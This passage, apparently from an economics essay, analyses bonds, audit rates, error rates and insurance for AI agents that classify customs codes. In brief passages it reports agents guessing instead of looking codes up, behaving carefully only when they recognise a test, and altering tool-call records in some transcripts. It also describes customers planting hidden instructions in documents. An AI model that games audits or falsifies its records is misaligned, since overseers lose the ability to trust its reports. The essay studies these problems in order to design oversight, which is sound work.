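|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | none | n/a | $2,000 | $1,178 | honesty |
| $1,000 | $700 | certain | $950 | $345 | honesty |
| $1,000 | $700 | one in ten | $950 | $1,095 | theft |
| $150 | none | n/a | $300 | $337 | theft |
| $150 | $105 | certain | $143 | $99 | honesty |
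| $150 | $105 | one in ten | $143 | $313 | theft |

When an agent that steals always loses its stake, the stake reduces the large agent's advantage from honesty over theft from $822 to $605, but honesty still pays more. The small agent was close to the point where theft and honesty pay equally, and the stake moves it from theft to honesty. Gatta and colleagues prove that, when reputation changes very slowly, a larger stake can raise temptation for some agents but never makes theft the better choice for an agent that was honest before. Their proof requires that the stake is smaller than the amount an agent can steal and that the fee always exceeds the cost of locking up the stake. In simulations where reputation changed faster, the range of reputations at which theft paid also generally shrank as the stake grew.

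This reassurance depends on every theft ending in forfeiture. If the marketplace can prove only one theft in ten, the $700 stake leads the large agent, which would otherwise be honest, to steal. The agent still pays the full cost of locking up $700 in every period, but a theft now costs it only $70 on average. With an audit probability of p, a larger stake reduces temptation for every agent only if r is less than p(1 − β), a much stricter condition when audits are rare. In this example, honesty becomes the better choice again only if more than 27 percent of thefts end in forfeiture. Cheaper capital would also help. If r were 0.05, honesty would be worth $1,300 to the large agent, and it would not steal even with a one-in-ten chance of forfeiture. Raising the stake without enough auditing can therefore encourage theft, at least where capital is expensive.

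Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when the stake costs more to lock up than honest work earns. In the base case, where w is $10 and r is 0.01, this happens when the bond exceeds $1,000. Suppose the marketplace audits one job in 25 and asks for a $1,250 bond. The expected penalty is still $50, so the deterrence condition holds for an operator that gains $50 by guessing. But honest work now loses $2.50 per job, so honest operators leave. An operator that gains $80 by guessing is not deterred, because it still makes $27.50 per job on average. To avoid driving out honest operators, the marketplace must keep the bond at or below w/r. Deterring a $50 gain then requires an audit probability of at least rg/w, or one job in twenty.

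A large stake may lead even honest agents to do worse work. In the model, better work improves an agent's reputation and brings in more business, but more business requires a larger stake. The more the stake costs, the less the agent gains from doing better work. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. More auditing allows a smaller stake, so it can improve honest agents' work as well as deter cheating.

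The marketplace can also reduce r by paying operators the interest their deposits earn. If that halved r in the base case, the cheapest combination would be to audit about 7 percent of jobs and require a bond of about $707, at a total cost of $7.07 per job.

### When the bond goes back too early

Guessed codes may come to light only when a shipment reaches the border. If the marketplace has already returned the bond by then, there is nothing left to take. Suppose that the cases an audit would catch take 30 days to come to light on average, and that discovery is equally likely on each day until it happens. If the marketplace holds the bond for L days, the share of these cases that it discovers in time is 1 − e^(−L/30), and deterrence requires

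pS(1 − e^(−L/30)) ≥ g.

If the audit rate is one in ten and the gain is $50, a longer holding period reduces the bond but raises its cost, because r is 0.01 per 30 days.

| Days held | Share discovered in time | Bond needed | Cost of the bond per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | $1,764 | $5.88 |
| 30 | 63% | $791 | $7.91 |
| 90 | 95% | $526 | $15.79 |

A large bond held briefly costs less than a small bond held for a long time, but only operators that can afford the large bond benefit. An operator with $600 would have to leave the money in escrow for about 54 days. If the marketplace required a $500 bond and returned it after 30 days, it would have to audit about one job in six instead of one in ten.

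Faster audits relax both limits. If the average delay fell to 15 days, a bond held for 30 days could be $578 instead of $791. The pattern of delays also matters. If every audit took exactly 30 days, a bond held for 29 days would deter no one, while a bond held for 31 days would deter as well as one held for a year.

*AgentCity* returns the stake as soon as an agent successfully completes its task, which is safe for failures that show up at delivery. But for violations that take 30 days to surface on average, a bond returned after three days would have to be about $5,250.

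The marketplace can avoid most of this cost by choosing at delivery which jobs to audit. It returns the bond at once for the nine jobs in ten that it won't audit and holds it for 90 days on the rest. The average holding period falls to nine days, and the $526 bond costs $1.58 per job instead of $15.79. The operator then knows which jobs are under audit, so the logs must be stored where it cannot alter them. The marketplace also can't take the bond if a later complaint reveals a violation in an unaudited job, because it has already returned the money.

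For those, the marketplace could hold back part of the price. Employers could do much the same with a pension that workers lose if they misbehave. Dickens and colleagues call this the most natural way to build a bond out of deferred pay. American law limits it by giving workers a permanent right to their pensions after some years.

### Whose money is at stake

An agent with its own digital wallet can post a bond itself. If the operator can withdraw money from that wallet, losing $500 from it costs the operator as much as losing $500 from a bank account. If nobody can withdraw the money, losing it makes no one poorer, and the bond deters only if the prospect of losing it changes what the agent does.

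When the operator posts the bond, the loss reaches the agent's behaviour through the operator's decisions. Those decisions require more than the deterrence condition suggests. Suppose the model guesses on 20 percent of jobs without anyone asking it to, and that for $2 per job the operator could use a better model that guesses on only 5 percent. Each guessed list costs the operator $50 in expected penalties but also saves it $50 in lookups. At pS = g, then, the operator has no reason to spend even one dollar on the better model. Spending $2 to avoid 15 guessed lists in every hundred jobs is worthwhile only if

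0.15 × (pS − 50) ≥ 2,

so the expected penalty must be at least $63.33. That takes a bond of about $633 at the usual audit rate, or an audit rate of nearly 13 percent with the usual bond. Marketplaces that worry more about careless operators than dishonest ones therefore need a margin above the deterrence condition.

An operator that can train the model has a more direct option. It can turn adverse findings into the kind of training signal that Agarwal and colleagues describe. But it would get few examples. If the agent guesses on 100 jobs and the marketplace audits one in ten, the operator receives about ten adverse findings. Operators that rent a model from another company may be unable to retrain it at all.

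A third party can post the bond for an operator that lacks the money. *AgentCity* suggests that agents with little capital pool their stakes and share any losses. Pooling makes the bond affordable but weakens the penalty on each operator. If ten operators share losses equally, an operator caught guessing pays only $50 of a $500 bond. To deter it, the marketplace would have to audit every job, or keep auditing one job in ten and require a $5,000 bond from the pool.

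Shavell's condition for making someone else liable applies here. Such liability reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A pool can restore its members' incentive to prevent harm by inspecting their agents or making a guilty member repay the others, but it then has to do some of the auditing itself. The company that built the model could also post bonds for its customers. It has more control than any operator over the model itself, but not over how each operator sets it up.

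### Changing names

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes a defendant who disappears and is never caught from one who is caught but cannot pay. An operator that changes its name is trying to disappear, but its bond stays in escrow. If every job requires a full $500 bond, the operator also has just as much to lose under its new name.

Lowering the bond for operators with good records can weaken deterrence. Suppose that after 100 clean jobs an operator has to post only $100, which saves it $4 per job in the cost of locking up capital. If an adverse finding takes the $100 and resets its record, the operator also loses $4 on each of the next 100 jobs, for a total loss of $500. With one audit in ten, the expected penalty is still $50. But an operator with a second identity that already has 100 clean jobs can switch to it, and the expected penalty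 falls to $10. To deter this operator with a $100 bond, the marketplace would have to audit every second job. An operator about to leave the market also faces an expected penalty of only $10, even without a second identity.

Gatta and colleagues compare two penalties for an agent caught stealing. The agent either keeps its identity and gets a bad rating, or has to start again with a new identity. Starting again generally deters theft better, because the agent loses its whole record rather than part of its score. Their model somewhat favours this result, because it counts one theft as no more than a single very bad review. A marketplace that wants the stronger penalty has to close the old account itself, because a thief would otherwise keep whichever identity was worth more.

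### How language models respond to penalties

It is unclear whether the prospect of losing money changes a model's behaviour directly. The closest experiments tested fines and other sanctions, not deposits that an agent would lose after an audit.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. When players could punish one another, people's contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens, while language models' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The models often punished the most generous player, sometimes in the first round before anyone had provoked it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how models respond to punishment for cheating.

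*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town in which sanctions did fall on offenders. The town's ten agents all used the same Grok model and could work, vote, steal and attack one another. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction. In ten runs of two simulated days each, the agents committed 272 crimes and received 57 sanctions. After half of the sanctions, the sanctioned agent offended again within about an hour of simulated time.

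One agent committed 86 percent of the crimes and received 54 of the sanctions. It had been instructed to create conflict, including through physical confrontation. Crime also remained profitable. By the researchers' rough calculation, intimidating someone earned 80 points and a sanction deducted 210, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points even if every report was proven. A sanction would have needed to deduct about 242 points to satisfy the deterrence condition, so the agent's persistence does not show that it would have ignored an adequate penalty.

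The results for the other nine agents are slightly more hopeful. They committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when a signed record proved every genuine report. However, the instructions also told agents in the second group that a reported crime would always be proven, so the difference may come from the statement, the proof or both. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite *Law in Silico*, another simulation, in which agents making one-off decisions committed fewer crimes when they believed the punishment was more severe.

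Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) ran the most direct test of stated fines in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*. They gave 12 language models the role of a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation called for certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. Breaking the rule saved the company $2,400. They worded the regulation as an order, as a neutral fact or as optional, and combined each wording with four levels of enforcement. They ran every combination 25 times on each model.

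The first level had no mention of a fine. The other three had a $2,400 fine with detection "unlikely", a $4,800 fine with detection "possible", and a $7,200 fine with detection "likely". The researchers estimated the expected fines at $480, $2,400 and $5,760. A purchaser who compared only costs would break the rule at the lowest fine and obey it at the highest.

Some models came close to this pattern once the instructions mentioned a fine. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the regulation was an order with no fine, 34 percent of the time with the small fine, and every time with the large fine. Gemma 4 31B's compliance fell from 100 to 48 percent with the small fine, while five other models still complied every time. With the neutral wording, the small fine reduced compliance in half of the models, including Kimi K2.5, which fell from 93 to 40 percent. Okamoto and colleagues compare this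 to a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the fine from that of the audit probability, because the two always rose together. Compliance may have fallen because the fine was small or because the instructions called detection unlikely. The results therefore cannot show whether a larger bond could replace audits in the model's reasoning, as it can in the operator's calculations. The fine would also have fallen on the company, not the assistant, so the experiment is a better guide to bonds posted by operators than by agents.

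Other information sometimes mattered more than the size of the fine. With the neutral wording and the small fine, telling the model that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8 to 92 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12 to 80 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. In the same setup, having an employee mention an urgent deadline brought every model's compliance down to 9 percent or less. News of real forfeitures might therefore influence some agents more than the size of their own bond, but an impatient customer could undo the effect.

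Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the figures out of the instructions for models that treat a fine as a price. An operator can follow this advice without weakening its own incentive, because it stands to lose the $500 whether or not the model knows about the bond.

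## How audits before deployment can set the size of a bond

In most of the examples so far, the operator could have looked up the customs codes but chose to guess. Other agents get codes wrong unintentionally, perhaps because the model confuses screws with bolts. A bond does not make such a model more accurate, but the marketplace can try to keep the agent out, which economists call screening. It can screen agents with a bond or by testing them in advance, and the test result may change how large a bond the marketplace needs to require.

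### Why good agents are hard to pick out

An agent or tool usually enters a market with a description written by its provider. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools, lets providers write what they like in these descriptions. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that descriptions commonly fail to match what the tools support. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) describes one type of mismatch, "overclaimed functionality", in which the description promises something the code cannot do.

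*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument to these descriptions. Suppose a correct customs list is worth $400 to an importer and a wrong one is worth nothing. Half of the agents are careful and get 98 percent of lists right, while the other half are careless and get 60 percent right. An importer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $316, the average value. If a careful agent costs $330 per list to run, its operator leaves the market, and the remaining lists are worth only $240 on average. This process, in which a single price for all agents drives out the better ones, is called adverse selection.

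Mittal proves that if claims are free and nobody checks them, buyers cannot tell good agents from bad ones by their descriptions. Good agents may still stay in the market if the average price covers their costs, but their operators have no reason to pay for improvements that buyers cannot see. Mittal also assumes that providers know how good their agents are. This is doubtful because language models judge their own competence poorly.

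A credential can separate good agents from bad ones if it costs a good agent less than recognition is worth and costs a bad agent more than that. *Delegation Rights* (2026) derives a similar cutoff for certification and warns that an unnecessarily costly or opaque standard becomes a barrier to entry. Mittal mainly has tests and independent attestations in mind, but a bond can meet the same condition.

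### A bond as an entry test

Suppose careless agents fail on 40 percent of jobs and careful ones on 2 percent. The failures are honest mistakes that save the operator nothing, and both kinds of operator earn a surplus of $10 per job before the cost of the bond. An audit of a failed job always finds the failure, and the marketplace then takes the whole bond. If q is the failure rate, the bond costs the operator

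rS + pqS

per job, where rS is the cost of locking up the money and pqS is the average loss from forfeits. An operator enters only if the total is less than $10.

| Audit probability p | Bond S | Cost to a careless operator | Cost to a careful operator | Who enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $500 | $25.00 | $6.00 | only the careful |
| 0.02 | $500 | $9.00 | $5.20 | both |
| 0.02 | $750 | $13.50 | $7.80 | only the careful |
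| 0 | $900 | $9.00 | $9.00 | both |
| 0 | $1,100 | $11.00 | $11.00 | neither |

A $500 bond keeps careless agents out only if the marketplace audits more than one job in forty, so auditing one in fifty is not enough. If the marketplace audits one job in ten, the bond costs careless agents more than they can earn and leaves careful agents with $4 per job.

A larger bond can make up for some missing audits, but the range of bonds that admit only careful operators narrows as audits become rarer. That range is $200 to $833 at an audit rate of one in ten, and $556 to $962 at one in fifty. Without audits there is no such range, because the bond then costs careful and careless operators the same.

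Careless agents may also be cheaper to run. If a careless operator saved more than $15 per job by using a cheaper model, it would enter despite the $25 cost of the bond.

A bond also works as a screen only if operators know how often their agents fail. An operator that wrongly believes its agent is careful expects the bond to cost $6 per job, so it enters the market. If auditors check one job in ten, the operator does about 25 jobs on average before it first loses the deposit, and by then importers have received about ten bad lists. Testing the agent before deployment could warn both the operator and importers, because on 50 lists with known answers, a careful agent would fail about once and a careless one about 20 times.

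### When a good test result allows a smaller bond

Passing such a test doesn't automatically justify a smaller bond. At an audit rate of one in ten, screening requires a bond of just over $200, but deterring a $50 gain from guessing requires $500. The operator of a careful agent can still instruct it to guess, so the bond has to stay at $500 even for agents that pass. If the gain were only $10, a $100 bond would deter guessing, and the marketplace could ask for $100 from agents that pass the test and a little over $200 from the rest.

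An advance audit might also find that the agent's software cannot return a code without first querying the database. If the operator can't turn off this requirement, it has much less to gain by cheating, so the bond can be smaller.

Test results can also determine how much an agent may spend. Suppose a marketplace accepts an average loss of $20 per purchase, and a failed purchase loses the whole amount. It could let a careful agent spend $1,000 per purchase and a careless one $50. If half the agents were careless and the marketplace could not tell which, its limit for every agent would be about $95. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes similar graduated limits, with value caps and mandatory oversight for agents with little earned trust and minimal intervention for those with good reputations.

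However, the higher limit also increases how much an operator could steal. If one in ten transactions is audited, deterring a theft of the $1,000 would take a $10,000 bond. A good test result can therefore show that the higher limit is justified given the risk of accidents, while the marketplace still needs a larger bond to deter theft.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that admits an action only if the agent's bond covers the largest possible payout for that action plus all exposure still open. An agent with a $500 bond and $300 already at risk could not start a job with a maximum payout of $250. The system also checks that the possible damage is bounded and that someone can measure and repair it, but it requires as large a bond from a careful agent as from a careless one.

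### The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) bases an agent's spending limit on three tests run in advance, each scored from 0 to 1. One shortens the agent's instructions to different lengths and checks whether it still follows the constraints. Another questions the agent over five turns, ending with a fabricated claim to see whether the agent accepts it. The third puts pressure on the agent's answers to ethical dilemmas.

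Each of the three scores qualifies the agent for a tier, and the lowest of these tiers applies. If tier 2 required 0.5, tier 3 required 0.7 and tier 4 required 0.9, an agent with scores of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.55 would be in tier 2. An agent that ignores its instructions therefore cannot compensate by being good at spotting fabrications. The permitted actions range from small pre-approved tasks to hiring other agents and self-modification, and the budget ceiling rises with each tier.

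The rule also means that a flaw in any one test can put an agent in the wrong tier. In the ethics test, an agent gets a positive score only if it changes its position or becomes clearly less confident. An agent that holds firm to a sound position throughout would score zero and stay in the bottom tier.

Baxi offers proofs of three properties, all of them weaker than they sound:

- **Bounded exposure.** The penalties in an agent's active contracts never add up to more than its tier's ceiling. This follows almost directly from imposing the ceiling. It limits the agreed penalties, which may be lower than the harm, and if an agent drops a tier in the middle of a job, it holds only if the system cancels some contracts.
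- **Incentive to invest in robustness.** An agent gains more by improving its weakest test score than by becoming more capable. The proof uses a profit formula that leaves out capability, so extra capability earns nothing by assumption. In a real market, the more capable of two agents in the same tier would probably win more work. The formula also omits the cost of improving a score.
- **Safety as the economy grows.** Average robustness, weighted by exposure, never falls as agents join. The proof shows only that a newcomer contributes a positive amount, which isn't enough. If an agent with $1,000 of exposure and a score of 0.9 is joined by one with $500 and 0.6, the average drops to 0.8.

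The system lowers an agent's scores as its certificate ages, multiplying each by e^(−λt), where t is the time since certification and λ is the rate of decay. If λ is 0.01 per day, an agent that scored 0.9 falls below a threshold of 0.7 after about 25 days and has to take the tests again. The decline is fastest at the start, although Baxi describes it as slow at first and faster later.

Random re-audits are meant to catch sudden changes between scheduled tests. At each step, the probability of a re-audit is 1 − e^(−μt), where t is now the time since the last audit and μ is larger for higher tiers. This makes a re-audit unlikely soon after the previous one. With one draw a day and μ at 0.01, an agent has an 86 percent chance of going five days after an audit without another. A constant daily probability would make a re-audit as likely right after an audit as later.

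An agent that fails a re-audit drops to a lower tier, but this penalty matters little to an operator about to leave the market. Baxi suggests that deposits of computing resources, public audit records or payments held in escrow could enforce the limits, but leaves the choice and the amounts to later work. It therefore remains open whether a higher tier should require a smaller bond, because the agent fails less often, or a larger one, because it controls more money.

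The re-audits do not settle this, because they test the agent again rather than inspect its past jobs. Baxi relies on a program to check the output of every contract and excludes tasks that no program can check. If that check caught every violation, the bond would only have to match the gain from cheating. For work that needs human inspection, the marketplace would still need ordinary audits and a bond large enough for the tier's spending limit.

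### How an insurer could price an audit

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) provides much of the machinery an insurer would need. A provider makes a promise that a program can check, such as never returning a customs code without a database query. The provider sets a payout for violations and puts a reserve into a smart contract. As the agent works, software records its tool calls and sends the user signed fingerprints of the record, so the provider cannot alter the record unnoticed.

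A user who suspects a violation files a claim with a small deposit. An independent verifier compares the full record with the fingerprints and runs the check. If it finds a violation, the user gets the deposit back plus the payout. Otherwise, the provider keeps the deposit. The user also wins if the provider fails to produce a matching record within three days.

Hua and colleagues tested the checks on three benchmarks. The system caught 63.6 percent of the 709 runs that contained violations. After they changed the software in two of the benchmarks to record more information, such as users' approvals, in a structured form, the system caught 79.8 percent, and false alarms rose from 6.7 to 7.4 percent of clean runs.

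These averages combine very different results. In a benchmark where attackers tried to hijack the agent, simple rules about permitted recipients caught 93 percent of successful attacks. In a customer-service benchmark with more complicated policies, the system caught 18 percent of runs with violations at first and 60 percent with better records. Office work such as customs classification is probably more like the customer-service benchmark.

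Despite its name, the system has no insurer. The provider funds the reserve, so the system is closer to a bond that the provider posts for itself. Hua and colleagues do not work out how large the reserve or the payouts should be, but an audit before deployment could supply those amounts.

Suppose an operator has 100 jobs open, the system catches 60 percent of failures, and each caught failure leads to a $500 payout. An insurer should expect claims of $6 per job if the audit before deployment shows that the agent fails on 2 percent of jobs, and $120 per job if it shows a failure rate of 40 percent. If failures are independent, a reserve of $2,000 would cover all claims from 100 jobs about 99 percent of the time for the agent with the 2 percent failure rate. The agent with the 40 percent rate would need about $17,000 for the same coverage.

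Without the audit, an insurer facing equal numbers of careful and careless operators would have to charge at least $63 per job. A careful operator with a surplus of $10 could pay $6 but not $63, so adverse selection would return in the insurance market. However, a lower premium doesn't always mean less harm. With the poorer records, which revealed only 18 percent of violations, a careless operator's expected claims would fall to $36 per job, but importers would receive just as many bad lists.

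*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends this use of test results while insurers lack claims data. Ordinary tests would estimate how often an agent fails, and deliberate attempts to break it would show how costly a failure could be. The paper reports that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 percent for good security. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea. The company's standard, AIUC-1, requires quarterly tests. Fortune (2025) describes the standard as a set of auditable safeguards for agents.

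Insurers can also combine premiums with bonds. In *Insured Agents*, Hu and Chen (2025) propose that insurers post the stake for agents in return for premiums and access to audit the agents. An insurer may also ask the operator for collateral, which offsets what the insurer pays after a covered failure (*Quantifying Trust*, 2026). A poor test result could therefore raise the premium, the bond or both.

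A test result alone is not enough to set a price, because the same mistake can cost one customer far more than another. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) estimates losses from agents' logs and information about each customer and task. On simulated jobs, the average pricing error was $569 with this method, compared with about $17,700 with a flat price for the product. The researchers' own rules generated the simulated losses, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would predict real claims. Xu and colleagues also conclude that insurers can price only agents with a defined role, limited permissions and comparable histories. This would exclude a general-purpose assistant but might include an agent that classifies customs codes.

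Failures may also occur together. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. If a faulty update made the careful agent as unreliable as the careless one, its next 100 jobs would produce about $12,000 in claims against a $2,000 reserve.

### Agents that change after certification

A certificate applies to the version the auditor tested. Baxi's system records a digital fingerprint of the model and cancels the certificate if the model changes. But an operator that rents its model from another company can't compute that fingerprint, and the company may replace the model without notice. Under Mittal's proposal, old evidence would also expire when the version changes, but someone would have to notice or disclose the change. Trout and colleagues recommend frequent retesting, for example every quarter, but a change made just after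 a test could go unnoticed for almost three months.

A discount for certified agents makes such changes more dangerous. In the example where guessing saves only $10, passing the test lowers the bond from just over $200 to $100. If the operator then switches to a careless model, the $100 bond costs it only $5 per job, so it stays in the market. The larger bond would have cost more than the operator's $10 surplus and driven it out.

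Later audits can limit the damage. If the marketplace audits one job in ten, an agent that fails on 40 percent of jobs has an 87 percent chance of at least one adverse finding within 50 jobs, compared with about 10 percent for a careful agent. The marketplace could restore the larger bond after any adverse finding. This would catch most changed agents, though some would deliver about 20 bad lists first.

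An agent might also be careful only when it recognises a test. Baxi proposes changing the questions regularly and using at least three different models to score the answers. These measures help against memorised answers and biased scoring, but an agent may recognise a new question as a test just as easily as an old one. Mittal suggests sending the agent tasks whose answers the caller already knows, and a marketplace could disguise these as ordinary orders.

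Preparing for an audit is even harder for an agent when the marketplace chooses which real job to audit only after delivery, provided the agent cannot edit the evidence. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of a security breach in which agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed.

Good test results are therefore a poor reason to reduce audits after deployment. With an audit rate of one in fifty, the $500 bond would no longer keep out an agent that was careful only in tests.

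## When audits make mistakes or can be influenced

The inspector who reads the customs agent's log will miss some guesses, perhaps because they fall outside the sample. The inspector may also mistake an honest list for a guessed one, for example because the agent reused answers stored from an earlier job and the log shows too few lookups. Let d be the share of guessed lists that an audit catches, and f the share of honest lists that it wrongly condemns. The original deterrence condition assumed that d was 1 and f was 0.

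### How errors narrow the choice of bond

An operator that guesses now loses its bond with probability pd, and an honest one loses it with probability pf. Guessing brings no profit if the difference between the two expected losses is at least as large as the gain, so the bond must satisfy

S ≥ g/(p(d − f)).

Honest operators must also find the work worthwhile. Each job costs them rS for the locked-up money and pfS in wrongful forfeits, and they stay only if their surplus w covers both:

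S ≤ w/(r + pf).

In the base case, with d = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the bond has to be between $568 and $833. If f rises to 0.1, the bond has to be at least $625 and at most $500, so no bond works.

| False-positive rate f | Usable bonds, one job in ten audited | Usable bonds, one job in five audited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $556 to $1,000 | $278 to $1,000 |
| 0.02 | $568 to $833 | $284 to $714 |
| 0.05 | $588 to $667 | $294 to $500 |
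| 0.10 | none | $313 to $333 |
| 0.15 | none | none |

More frequent audits allow a smaller bond, which is cheaper to lock up, but they do not reduce the amount honest operators lose to wrongful forfeits. At the smallest bond that deters guessing, an honest operator loses an average of gf/(d − f) per job, which does not depend on p or S. The loss is $1.14 when f is 0.02 and $6.25 when f is 0.1. At 0.15 it reaches $10, which is the operator's whole surplus even before paying for capital. Above some error rate, no combination of bond size and audit frequency works, and the marketplace needs more accurate inspectors.

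Missed violations do less damage than false positives. If d fell from 0.9 to 0.82 while f stayed at 0.02, the minimum bond would rise to $625, just as it does when f rises to 0.1. But the maximum would stay at $833, because honest operators lose nothing when an audit misses a guessed list.

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) derives the same deterrence condition for courts and tests it on students in Milan. Each student had €10 and could take another €10 from a stranger. The fine for theft was also €10, and a thief who paid it kept the stolen money. When every thief paid and no innocent student did, 29 percent stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81 percent stole, and when half of the innocent students had to pay it, 87 percent did. A larger follow-up found a wider gap between the two kinds of error, 75 percent against 92 percent. The gap disappeared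 when the researchers adjusted the starting money so that the fine hurt equally in both cases, which suggests that wrongful fines weakened deterrence more only because they fell on poorer people. The fine was too small to offset errors of either kind. Nobody could leave the game, so the experiment does not test how errors affect participation.

Henrik Lando, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, objects that some wrongful convictions do not weaken deterrence. Someone who decides against robbing a bank cannot be convicted of that robbery, because it never happens. They could still be convicted of somebody else's robbery, but robbing a bank themselves would not lower that risk. An auditor who blames the wrong one of two agents makes this kind of mistake, so f drops out of the deterrence condition but stays in the participation condition. With f at 0.1, deterrence would require a bond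 of at least $556 and participation a bond of no more than $500, so no bond would meet both conditions. Lando's objection does not apply when an inspector misreads the log of a randomly chosen honest job, because the inspector then reports an offence that never happened.

### How accurate audits are

With the better of the two sets of error rates that Hua and colleagues measured (d = 0.798 and f = 0.074), no bond would work at an audit rate of one in ten, because it would have to be at least $691 but no more than $575. At a rate of one in five, any bond from $345 to $403 would work.

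If the inspector were as unreliable as Qwen3.5 9B, the language model that judged helpfulness in Sun and colleagues' survey, honest operators would lose at least $58 per job to wrongful forfeits. Customs codes are less a matter of opinion than helpfulness is, so a competent inspector should be much more reliable, but one who checks translations or legal drafts might not be.

Making an audit more sensitive can do more harm than good if it also adds false alarms. *Priced, not passed* (2026) tested AI agents as auditors of Brazilian accounts and priced their mistakes using the fines in the law. In most of the settings tested, adding an agent to a strong set of fixed rules cost more than using the rules alone, because the agent added false alarms. The cheapest arrangement used a vision model only to transcribe scanned pages, while the rules did the judging. In the customs market, a more sensitive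 audit that raised d from 0.9 to 0.95 and f from 0.02 to 0.08 would leave no usable bond at an audit rate of one in ten.

More auditing can also do harm if the marketplace leaves the bond unchanged. With a $600 bond and f at 0.02, guessing stops paying once the marketplace audits about 9.5 percent of jobs. Above that rate, extra audits only take more money from honest operators, who leave once the rate passes one job in three. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove a similar result for their lender. As long as deterrence is worth the wrongful flags it causes, accuracy is highest at the audit rate that just stops cheating. In their model, some audit rate always deters cheats without driving away honest applicants, because both want acceptance. But an honest customs operator earns $10 from a job on which guessing would save it $50, so it has much less reason to put up with mistakes.

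The risk of a wrongful finding also grows with each audit. *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms* (2026) describes a reward that honest participants receive only if no random check ever wrongly rejects them, so their chance of receiving it shrinks with every round. An honest operator faces the same problem if it loses its account after a single adverse finding. Suppose one job in ten is audited at random, and f is the chance that an audit wrongly finds against an honest operator. Within 100 jobs, the operator has an 18 percent chance of losing its account if f is 0.02, and a 63 percent chance if f is 0.1.

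### Why blockchains have less trouble with this

Slashing became common on blockchains that mostly avoid false positives. Their validators post a stake to vote on new blocks of transactions, and lose some of it if they sign two conflicting messages. The signatures prove the offence. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) defines "accountable safety" as a guarantee that, after a safety failure, cryptographic evidence will identify violators and will implicate honest validators only with negligible probability, so f is practically zero. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) calls penalties based on such evidence algorithmic slashing, as opposed to social slashing, which depends on a vote, a court or some other outside authority. Penalties based on audits of customs codes are usually social slashing, since someone has to decide whether a code was a guess.

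Even when a signature proves what a validator did, it doesn't show why. *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021) explains that a validator can lose its signing history while moving its database and then contradict an earlier message by accident. Ethereum's first slashing allegedly happened this way, and developers later created a standard format for moving the history safely. According to *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (2024), stricter slashing makes existing validators behave better, but the risk to honest ones discourages new validators from joining. This trade-off is similar to the two limits on S.

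Outsiders can also cause adverse findings. *Incentives Don't Solve Blockchain's Problems* (2019) warns that if a blockchain punishes everyone who builds on the wrong version of its history, attackers can get honest users punished by sending them wrong versions and withholding the right one. Hua and colleagues similarly expect some customers to trick an agent into breaking its promises, for instance through hidden instructions in a document, and then claim the payout. They would let such claims succeed, because an agent should keep to its policy whatever it reads. This rule is reasonable, but an operator deciding whether to stay in the market will count those losses along with the ones caused by the inspector's mistakes.

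### Appeals

A second inspection can make a bond usable again. Suppose f is 0.1 and the marketplace slashes only if another inspector, working independently and equally prone to error, confirms the finding. Both inspectors will reject 81 percent of guessed lists but only 1 percent of honest ones. The minimum bond stays at $625, because d − f is still 0.8, and the maximum rises from $500 to $909. Only adverse findings need a second inspection, so the extra inspections cost about 50 cents per honest job.

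*EigenAI* (2026) checks the output of AI models in two stages. Small random audits rerun some of the work but cannot lead directly to slashing. Slashing requires a formal challenge, after which a committee reruns the computation and at least two-thirds of its members must agree. This suits EigenAI because its models always produce exactly the same output for the same input, so a mismatch is strong evidence that the original output was wrong.

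Two inspectors who read the same incomplete log are likely to make the same mistake. If the second inspection overturned only half of the wrongful findings and also one in ten of the correct ones, the usable range would shrink to $658–$667.

The marketplace could instead wait for the operator to appeal, but guilty operators would then appeal too. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes that anyone who disputes a language model's finding put up a stake, which they lose unless a new review overturns the finding. If the bond is $600 and the review clears nine in ten innocent operators and one in ten guilty ones, a stake of about $70 would be enough to deter guilty operators from appealing. On average, a guilty operator that appealed would recover $60 of its bond and lose $63 of its stake, while an innocent one would recover $540 and lose $7. If only innocent operators appealed, the bond would deter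 guessing and still leave honest operators with a profit, even with f at 0.1. The main drawback is that an operator with all its money in the disputed bond may not have another $70.

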